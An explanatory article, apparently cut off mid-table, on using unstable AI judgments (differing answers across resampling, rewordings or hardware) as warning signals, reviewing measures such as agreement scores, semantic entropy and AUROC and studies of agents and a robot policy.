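# Unstable model judgments as a signal to act cautiously

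## What an unstable judgment is and how to measure its worth as a warning

An AI system can give different answers to what is essentially the same question. A language model asked twice who voiced a cartoon character may name a different actor each time. A driving system may label the object ahead "vehicle", then "unknown", then "vehicle" again, and the car has to brake or carry on before anyone can check which label was right. The software of an Uber test car similarly kept changing its label for a pedestrian before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

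Many researchers hope that a model's shifting answers can serve as a warning. If these answers are wrong more often than stable ones, the system could treat a shift as a cue to slow down, ask or stop. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the use of uncertainty is changing, from a score that people read afterwards to a signal that steers the system while it runs.

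A judgment is an answer, label or chosen action that a model gives for one input at one moment. It is unstable if it changes across repeated samples, rewordings, time steps or models while the right answer stays the same. A flip is one such change between two queries. If only one answer is right, a flip proves that at least one of the two judgments is wrong, but not which one. Steady answers prove much less, since a model can repeat the same mistake on every sample (a self-consistent error).

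### Where flips come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score zᵢ, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. One complete output is called a sample. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favors the more likely tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1 would have probabilities 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

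Random sampling is the most obvious cause of a flip. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon. Greedy decoding always gave "John Astin", which matched their reference answer, while random sampling sometimes gave "Ted Cassidy". Such flips reflect how the model spreads probability over the possible answers, so there is some reason to expect them to be more common when the model is wrong.

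Wording can also make a judgment unstable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched off random sampling and gave 13 models paraphrases checked for identical meaning. Individual answers changed, though average accuracy barely moved. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions both in the original wording and by majority vote over the paraphrases, yet its grade differed between the two on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. An answer that depends on phrasing probably rests on weak knowledge, so this kind of instability is also a plausible sign of error.

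Numerical noise produces flips even under greedy decoding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true.

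Such flips are rare and happen at near-ties. In *MarginGate* (2026), a study of five models, changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) recorded 62 flips in 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model. All of them came from the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, so the second token was at least 95% as probable as the first. A numerical flip is thus evidence of a near-tie between two tokens and of little else. It can still have large effects, because all the later text builds on the changed token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied only the hardware and the batch size, and one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

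Sometimes a model's judgment is unstable because the input is ambiguous. "Who won the championship in 2024?" has no single right answer until somebody names the sport. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself or from chance, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge about the world. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would settle the question. A complete sports almanac would not settle the championship question, since only the person asking can say which sport they meant, but it would help a model that knows the sport and has forgotten the winner. A single uncertainty score cannot separate the two kinds. The difference matters because, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a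 lookup or for deferring to someone else.

Varying answers are also not a reliable sign that a question is ambiguous. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the inference fails in both directions. If a model knows of only one championship, it may name the same winner under every reading of an ambiguous question. A model that is sensitive to phrasing may give different answers to rewordings of a clear question. This is a problem for Taparia and colleagues, who treat disagreement across paraphrases as a measure of "input ambiguity". Their paraphrases preserve the meaning, so the disagreement seems more like a weakness of the model.

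Finally, a judgment may change because new evidence has arrived. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that starts out unsure of dates and budget and becomes surer as the customer replies and the database returns results. Similarly, a driving system that labels an object "unknown" at a distance and "vehicle" when it is nearer has correctly flipped once. An agent that treated every flip as an alarm would become more cautious even when new evidence had improved its judgment. The sequence "vehicle", "unknown", "vehicle" is more worrying, because steadily accumulating evidence does not easily explain why the system returned to a label it had just dropped.

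### A change of label and a change of belief

Applying a cut-off to turn a probability into a label discards information. Suppose that a system reports "vehicle" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label although the probability has barely changed, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves the label the same although the system has gone from near certainty to almost even odds. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural scale for weighing evidence, the drop is about 57 times larger than the rise.

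Yuan and colleagues observed a small flip in a real model. In one run, the next token was "know", at 49.75%, ahead of "have", at 43.91%. Under another hardware configuration, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. A shift of about three points in each probability changed the text.

Anyone with access to the probabilities should therefore watch them as well as the labels. Many commercial models return only text, but sampling repeatedly and counting the labels can give a rough estimate of the probabilities.

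### Measuring instability

The measures below apply to groups of answers with the same meaning, so one has to group the answers before counting anything. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are one answer. The two accounts of Feynman's birthplace are also one answer for most purposes.

Suppose that ten samples split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The agreement score is the share of the most common answer, here 0.6. The answer entropy uses all the shares:

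H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy is measured in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when all the samples agree, and its maximum for three answers is ln 3, or 1.10. Splits with the same agreement score can have different entropies. A split of 6 and 4 also has an agreement score of 0.6 but an entropy of only 0.67, while a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same agreement score and an entropy of 1.23. The model seems to be choosing between two answers in the first case, and to have one preferred answer and several guesses in the second.

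Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If an answer appears in six of ten samples, its share under unlimited sampling could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The agreement score also limits how reliable the answers can be. If exactly one answer is right, the share of samples that are right cannot exceed the share that give the most common answer. A sample picked at random from the ten therefore has at most a 60% chance of being right, and the chance may be zero because all ten could be wrong.

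The flip rate is the share of cases in a set where the judgment changes at least once. It grows with the number of queries per case, so it means little without that number. If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time, two samples will differ in about 10% of cases and ten samples will contain a disagreement in about 40%.

### Measuring a warning

A measure of instability is a useful warning only if it separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual test is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher instability score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

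By this test, how useful instability is as a warning depends heavily on the task. Taparia and colleagues measured answer entropy over five random samples and, separately, over five paraphrases. On trivia questions the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, and the failure rate was 17% where both measures were low and 83% where both were high. On school arithmetic neither measure exceeded 0.53, and for Gemma 3 27B they fell to 0.33 and 0.38, meaning that steadier answers were more often wrong. The study graded answers by how much their text overlapped with a reference answer, which is a crude test for arithmetic and may explain part of the reversal. Results have also been weak for agents in long tasks. Oh and colleagues tried three existing uncertainty scores, none of them based on resampling, on simulated customer-service work and got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

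A high AUROC can also be misleading, because a predictor can achieve one without distinguishing failures from successes on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor with no access to the runs assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. Another 18 pairs come from within a single task and are ties, which count as half, and the predictor ranks the remaining pair backwards. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it is 0.5 within either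 task.

All the samples for a question share one agreement score, so the score applies to the question rather than to any individual answer. It is useful for deciding which questions to attempt or where to spend more computation, but it doesn't help determine whether the current attempt is the one that will fail.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases, not whether the score is calibrated. A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns confidence p, a fraction p turn out right. An agreement score of 0.6 may not correspond to a 60% chance of being right, so this has to be measured. Calibration alone is not enough either, because, as Lin and colleagues note, a predictor that always reports the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

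In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. For example, a system that would get 20 of 100 questions wrong might abstain on the 30 with the lowest agreement, which include 14 of the 20 errors. Coverage is then 0.7, and selective risk falls from 20% to 6/70, or about 9%. The system also withholds 16 answers that would have been right.

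### Two claims that need separate tests

The case for acting on instability rests on the claims that instability predicts error and that responding cautiously improves outcomes. The tests in the previous section cover only the first claim, but it is easy to treat them as evidence for the second as well.

Lin and colleagues state what the claim about action requires. Let U be the value of the final outcome. The advantage of intervening at a given point is

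A = E(U if the system intervenes) − E(U if it continues)

where both expectations depend on everything that has happened so far. The probability of failure does not fix this quantity. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely mistakes, but only the file is easy to close again.

Acting on a good predictor of failure can still make an agent fail more often. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail, and had it undo the agent's last step or add a warning. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94, though this figure pools different tasks and may partly reflect differences in their difficulty. The interventions cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points on a question-answering benchmark, but raised another agent's by 2.8 points on a household simulation where agents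 nearly always failed.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

and intervention helps only if p exceeds d / (r + d). In a pilot on the household tasks p was 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. That puts the break-even failure rate at 0.82, which the agent exceeded, and predicts a gain of about four and a half points. An agent that failed half the time would have lost 22 points with the same r and d. The predictor here was a trained classifier and not a measure of instability, but the formula makes no reference to where the warning comes from.

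Frequent intervention seems particularly risky. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller that intervened at a rate of 0.93 lowered a tool-using agent's overall score by 0.071. With a rule for when to stop intervening, the same controller intervened at a rate of 0.23 and raised the score by 0.034. The experiments could not establish that this controller beat a fixed schedule with a similar number of interventions, so the gain may have little to do with the agent's doubt.

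A warning must also come early enough to be useful. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), none of five uncertainty measures had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point of an agent's task. The best reached 0.85 only at the end, too late for a warning to save much. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only once the within-task AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they examined reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

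A fair test of the claim about action therefore has to include taking the action. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, proposes judging an alarm by whether the step it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure, and comparing alternatives at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, an alarm that triggers retries can look good merely because the agent got more attempts.

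## Asking one model the same question several times

The most direct way to find out whether a judgment is unstable is to ask for it again. The input and the settings stay the same, and only the random choice of tokens differs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw k samples at a temperature above zero, each in a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence the next.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample, such as the number at the end of a calculation, and set the reasoning aside.
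3. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
4. Either return the answer of the largest group, or measure how widely the samples spread over the groups, with the agreement score or the answer entropy.

The last step can use the same samples in two ways. A vote is meant to produce a better answer, while a measure of spread helps estimate whether to trust the answer without changing it. One method can work in cases where the other fails.

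### Voting

The first approach was voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled many such outputs, and took the most common final answer. The method, which they called self-consistency, rests on the hypothesis that different lines of sound reasoning reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

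In one example from "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models", a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two random samples reached the right answer, 25, by different calculations. Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the output's length-adjusted probability under the model made almost no difference (74.1%).

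Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model was more accurate on questions where its answers agreed more often, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer. Later work that treats unstable answers as a warning largely builds on that suggestion.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers are harder to group when they are sentences than when they are numbers or letters, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but only 0.33 if the first two are grouped as one meaning with probability 0.9. Entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy.

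The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, given the question. Both directions matter because "born in Paris" entails "born in France", but not the other way around. A small language model trained to recognize entailment runs the test. Each new answer joins the first group whose representative it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none.

The usual formula comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

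SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) = (total probability of the sampled answers in group c) / (total probability of all the sampled answers)

The probability of an answer here is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long answers do not count as unlikely just because they are long. If a company does not reveal token probabilities, P(c) can be the share of samples in group c. This "discrete" version is the answer entropy defined earlier, and it performed about as well.

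The original 2023 implementation averaged −ln P(c) over the groups with equal weights, an error that *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out. In the Paris example, equal weights give (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the rare answer "London" counts as much as the dominant one.

Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless obtained useful warnings from ten samples per question. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage of text. Just counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66. Farquhar and colleagues tested the corrected version on 30 combinations of models and tasks and found a mean AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning, so grouping is worthwhile when the answers are sentences.

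Automatically grouping answers by meaning also introduces errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with human ones and found that they agreed on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs of answers.

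Whether two answers count as the same also depends on how they will be used. An agent's proposed actions should presumably go in the same group if carrying them out would have the same effect. Two differently worded emails may then belong together, while payments of $100 and $1,000 belong in separate groups even though their text is nearly identical.

### Short answers and fixed choices

For short answers, the simplest version of the method does about as well as any. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models 130 prompts: 50 arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as listing three colors in a particular data format. They drew five samples per prompt and computed the entropy of the answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o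 figure is very uncertain because the model made only about 14 errors.

In their data, the majority answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%) when all five samples agreed, and in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%) when they did not. A system that answered only on full agreement would have avoided 61 of the 101 errors but also withheld 38 right answers.

The constraint tasks probably make these results look better than they should. On those tasks, the extracted "answer" was whether the output passed an automatic check, and the same check determined whether the output was correct. The AUROC there was 0.96, but a system that had the check could use it directly and wouldn't need an instability score. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.68 on arithmetic.

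Arana and colleagues also report that semantic entropy brought no measurable gain. This is unsurprising because they grouped answers by exact match after standardizing formats, which makes the two measures nearly identical. Their result supports skipping the entailment model when answers are numbers or letters, but it doesn't apply to answers written in sentences.

Full or nearly full agreement does not correspond to a fixed error rate either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 for each case, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was only 0.20 to 0.59 across models and tasks. GPT-4.1 had an agreement score of at least 0.8 on 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that score on 62% of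 the cases, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. When nearly all the scores are high, they can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and repeated wrong answers make up a large share of the errors.

### Agents that take several steps

An agent can vary in more ways than a model that answers a single question, since it can search for different things and read different documents but still reach the same answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed study of this. Four models each attempted 200 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. Each question requires combining facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs, and the agents could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer.

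Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions, or paths, among the ten runs, and called a question consistent if it had at most two paths and inconsistent if it had at least four.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, consistent questions | 86.4% | 85.9% | 82.3% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, inconsistent questions | 60.3% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
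| AUROC of best instability measure | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy, single run | 81.5% | 79.6% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, vote of three runs | 82.2% | 80.1% | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy when three runs agree | 87.8% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 73.4% |
| Coverage when three runs must agree | 61.8% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 64.7% |

Every model was more accurate on the questions it answered consistently, by 18 to 45 percentage points. The AUROCs are more modest. They are also somewhat inflated, because each is for whichever measure worked best for that model on these questions.

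Part of the gap exists because hard questions cause both varied behavior and wrong answers. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 points for three models and vanished for Claude. Among the 32 medium questions, it was positive for every model, though some groups had as few as six questions. Among the 36 hard questions, it reversed for three models. There were 61 cases in which a model was consistent on a hard question, and 52 of them counted as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were spelling variants, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", and a more lenient grading rule made the gap positive for all four models. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. As in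 the two-task example of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a score that mainly detects hard questions is still useful for choosing which questions to answer, but much less useful for judging a single run.

Asking a model how confident it is takes less compute than running it repeatedly. Mehta compared the two methods on 100 questions, running each question five times and asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in a separate query after each run. Agreement between runs did better for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74. Stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. Combining the two brought no improvement.

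This ranking does not seem to hold in general. In *Last Step Matters*, stated confidence was the measure that reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the end of long research tasks. On web-search questions it scored 0.85 to 0.92 for the two models compared, while none of ten consistency measures, each requiring eight runs, scored above 0.86. Agreement did better only on a set of expert exam questions. One possible reason is that an agent has clear evidence of failure after spending 30 steps unable to find a page, but not after being misled by a plausible paragraph. The studies also collected the ratings at different times, one after the run and the other at every step.

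Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5, and the first search query largely determined the path a run took. Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% on the rest. However, agreement at the second step predicted whether the final majority answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Comparing final answers works better, but it requires finishing the runs instead of stopping after two steps.

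Mehta also ran the four models on 50 coding tasks, and their ranking by consistency was the same. That experiment measured how much the number of steps varied and recorded success for only ten tasks, so it offers little evidence on whether instability predicts failure in coding.

### Why abstaining helped more than voting

In the lower rows of the table, a vote among three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the time.

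A made-up example shows how requiring agreement between runs can improve accuracy even when voting doesn't. Suppose an agent always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and on the other 30 is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong one. A single run gets 60 + 15 = 75 right on average. Voting doesn't improve on that, because the majority answer to each unstable question is still equally likely to be right or wrong. If the agent answers only when three runs agree, it answers all 70 stable questions but, on average, only 7.5 of the 30 unstable ones. On average, 63.75 of those 77.5 answers are right, or 82%.

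Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and it lowers accuracy on questions the model answers correctly only occasionally. Abstaining on unstable answers only requires stable answers to be right more often than unstable ones. Mehta argues that an agent's early wrong action sends the rest of the run down a wrong path, so its errors are systematic, whereas voting requires errors to scatter. This seems plausible and would explain why the large gains Wang and colleagues found on arithmetic did not carry over.

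The two gains are not really comparable, though, because accuracy under voting covers every question, while accuracy under abstention covers only the questions answered. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, makes the general point that withholding answers can raise accuracy among those that remain without correcting any. For Claude, a single run gave about 82 right and 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the three-run rule gave about 54 right and 8 wrong. The rule therefore withheld roughly 27 right answers to avoid 11 wrong ones. For Llama the trade-off was better, with 27 right answers withheld to avoid 20 wrong ones. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

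Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, since requiring three matching answers raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points, even though it had the highest AUROC of the four models. The coverage and accuracy figures imply that three Gemini runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of questions, compared with about 7% for each of the other models.

Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistent wrong behavior. But measured by paths, that rate was 9% for Gemini, no higher than for GPT-5 (9%) or Claude (10%). Gemini did have a larger share of questions with at least four paths and a wrong majority answer (19%). Its runs seem to have often taken different paths to the same wrong answer. If so, its errors showed up as variation in the paths but not in the answers, which would also explain the high AUROC, since Gemini's best measure was the number of paths. On the 122 questions where Gemini took at most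 two paths, it was right 86.5% of the time. A rule based on paths might therefore have worked for Gemini, though the paths were counted over ten runs, not three.

### How little three runs can establish

Three matching answers are weak evidence of stability. If the most common answer has probability p, then k independent runs all give it with probability pᵏ. For p = 0.7 and k = 3, that is 0.343, so a model that departs from its usual answer 30% of the time will still look stable in about a third of such tests.

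| Probability of the most common answer | All of 3 runs give it | All of 5 runs | All of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

The table also shows the opposite error, since a fairly stable judgment (p = 0.9) fails a three-run test 27% of the time and a ten-run test 65% of the time. So with more runs, it makes sense not to require unanimity. In Mehta's data, requiring four of five Claude runs to agree gave the same accuracy (87.8%) as requiring three of three and raised coverage from 62% to 67%. For Llama, the same change raised coverage by ten points and lowered accuracy by half a point.

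Mehta states the uncertainty as a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value. Let s be the agreement score in k runs and s* the true probability of the most common answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|s − s*| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the right-hand side is √(3.69 / 2k), which is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. With three runs, the bound gives almost no information. If two of the three agree, s is 0.67, and the interval from −0.12 to 1.45 contains every possible probability. If all three agree, we can conclude only that s* is at least 0.22.

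A direct calculation confirms that the problem is mostly the small sample, not the inequality. Each later run matches the first with probability at most s*, so the chance that k runs all agree is at most s* to the power k − 1. With s* = 0.22, three runs could still all agree almost 5% of the time. Ten matching runs are much more informative, because s* would have to be about 0.72 for that limit to reach about 5%.

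A three-run rule could reach 87% to 88% accuracy despite this bound because the bound applies to a single question, while the accuracy is an average over many. A noisy test can improve the average quality of the answers that pass but provide little information about any one of them, and the single case is what matters to an agent about to take one serious action.

Small samples also give coarse scores. Five samples can split in only seven ways, and the smallest entropy above zero, for a split of four to one, is 0.50. This is why Arana and colleagues found that every threshold up to 0.5 gave identical results. For each of 60 arithmetic problems, Sethi compared the greedy answer with three fresh samples. Only two greedy answers did not match all three samples, so the AUROC of 0.75 depended on those two problems.

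### What repeated runs require of an agent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and start from the same situation. Sometimes the runs are not even random. Mehta's first Gemini runs were identical more than 99% of the time because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting until he changed a second sampling setting. Someone unaware of this would have concluded from the agreement that the model was almost certain of every answer.

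Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. In a small test with 20 questions, Claude took a single path on every question at temperature zero and an average of 1.7 paths at 0.7. Its accuracy was 85% at both temperatures, so the lower one removed the variation that could warn of errors without reducing the number of errors.

Repeated runs pose a more serious problem when an agent changes its environment. Mehta's agents only read from a fixed collection of texts, so ten runs did no more harm than one. An agent that books flights would make three bookings in three runs. If the runs shared a database, the second would also start with the first run's changes, so a difference between their results might come from the changed data rather than an unstable judgment.

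One solution is to repeat the task in a simulation, but this is only useful if the simulation closely resembles the real environment. Another is to use a sandbox, an isolated copy of the actual environment. *LEAP* (2026) does this to make agents faster. A fast model proposes several actions ahead and carries them out in a copy of the environment. The main model then works out its own action at each point, and the system keeps the proposals before the first mismatch, along with the states they produced, without executing them again. The same method could run a task several times and compare the runs before committing any changes. This works for files and databases, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

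The third option is to sample proposals before executing any of them. In *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026), a small model proposes its next action twice. If the proposals match, the agent acts. Otherwise, it draws more proposals one at a time until at least 75% agree or it reaches a limit of four or eight, then takes the most common one. Because the agent doesn't act until the vote is over, this is the only one of the three options that doesn't require copying anything.

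However, it tests only the next step, and runs that agree now may diverge later. The near-chance AUROCs for agreement at the second step suggest that checking only the next step misses a good deal. On 30 simulated household tasks, the method used 39% to 65% fewer model calls than voting with a fixed number of samples. But every version, including a single greedy proposal per step, succeeded on 36.7% of attempts, and the greedy agent needed only 5.9 calls per task against 15 or 16. In the later *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi tried the four-proposal version with a stronger model. Success rose from 52 to 56 of 60 household tasks, with 2.2 times as many calls. This is encouraging, but it comes from one run per task.

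### What it costs

The cost of full repetition grows in proportion to the number of runs. Mehta puts the cost of three runs of a HotpotQA question at $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. Those runs took about five steps each. The coding tasks in the same study averaged between 10 and 82 steps, so running them three times would cost far more. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which give most of the benefit of voting.

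When a rule requires unanimity, the system can save money by stopping at the first disagreement. If the first two of three runs differ, the third cannot change the outcome. Starting all the runs at once saves time instead, because the wait is only as long as the slowest run.

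## Rewording or slightly altering the input

Drawing more samples cannot reveal that an answer depends on how someone happened to phrase the question, because every sample uses the same phrasing. A paraphrase test varies the wording instead. Faghih and colleagues ran theirs as follows:

1. A language model writes several rewordings of the question.
2. A filter drops any that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
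3. A language model checks that each remaining version asks for the same information, and an entailment model checks that each version entails the original and the other way around.
4. The tested model answers every version that passes, with random sampling switched off.
5. The researchers compare the answers and count the flips.

Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

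Average accuracy can hide these flips, as it did for the small Qwen model. Larger models also flip. The grade of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed between wordings on 30% of a set of hard factual questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what language models choose to deal with first, reworded 262 prompts and detected no reliable shift in the average choices of four models, but individual choices could still have flipped in both directions without changing the average much.

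### Why rewording differs from resampling

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, explain the difference by splitting the error in two. Suppose that a system queries a model K times, and that query k returns

Aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ

where a* is the right action, bₖ is the systematic error (bias) that comes with the wording used in query k, and εₖ is random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent, the mean of the K outputs has an expected squared error of

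E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖²

The first term is the square of the average bias and the second is the variance. When the system resamples one wording, all the bₖ are equal, so drawing more samples leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second in proportion to 1/K. With a bias of 3 and a noise variance of 4, the expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13 for one sample and 9 + 1 = 10 for the mean of four, and it stays above 9 however many samples the system draws.

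Different wordings have different biases, which may or may not cancel when the answers are averaged. Averaging four wordings with biases of 3, −3, 1 and −1 would reduce the error to 0 + 1 = 1. But if the original wording has no bias and three rewordings each have a bias of 3, the average bias is 2.25 and the error is about 5.1 + 1 = 6.1, compared with 4 for a single query in the original wording.

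Repeated answers to one wording differ only because of random error, while answers to different wordings can also differ because each wording has its own bias. Rewording can therefore expose a mistake that one phrasing causes every time, but not a bias that all the phrasings share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement.

*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) adds rewordings of the question to semantic entropy. But it is unclear whether altering the input generally gives a better warning than resampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output and found that none was consistently the best.

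### A robot that learned one phrasing

Li and colleagues tested the decomposition on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. Its developers had tuned it for LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with one fixed instruction for each of ten tasks, such as moving a particular black bowl onto a plate. The researchers replaced these instructions with paraphrases and ran 250 attempts under each condition.

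For each consensus, the robot executed the proposed action that was closest overall to the others. Averaging the proposals would be dangerous, since the mean of two good grasps from opposite sides would cause a collision.

| Action that the robot executes at each step | Success |
|---|---|
| Response to the training instruction | 85.6% |
| Consensus of four samples, all from the training instruction | 86.4% |
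| Consensus of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Consensus of four samples, all from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Whichever of three paraphrases gives the most confident action | 57.6% |
| Consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Response to one paraphrase | 47.6% |

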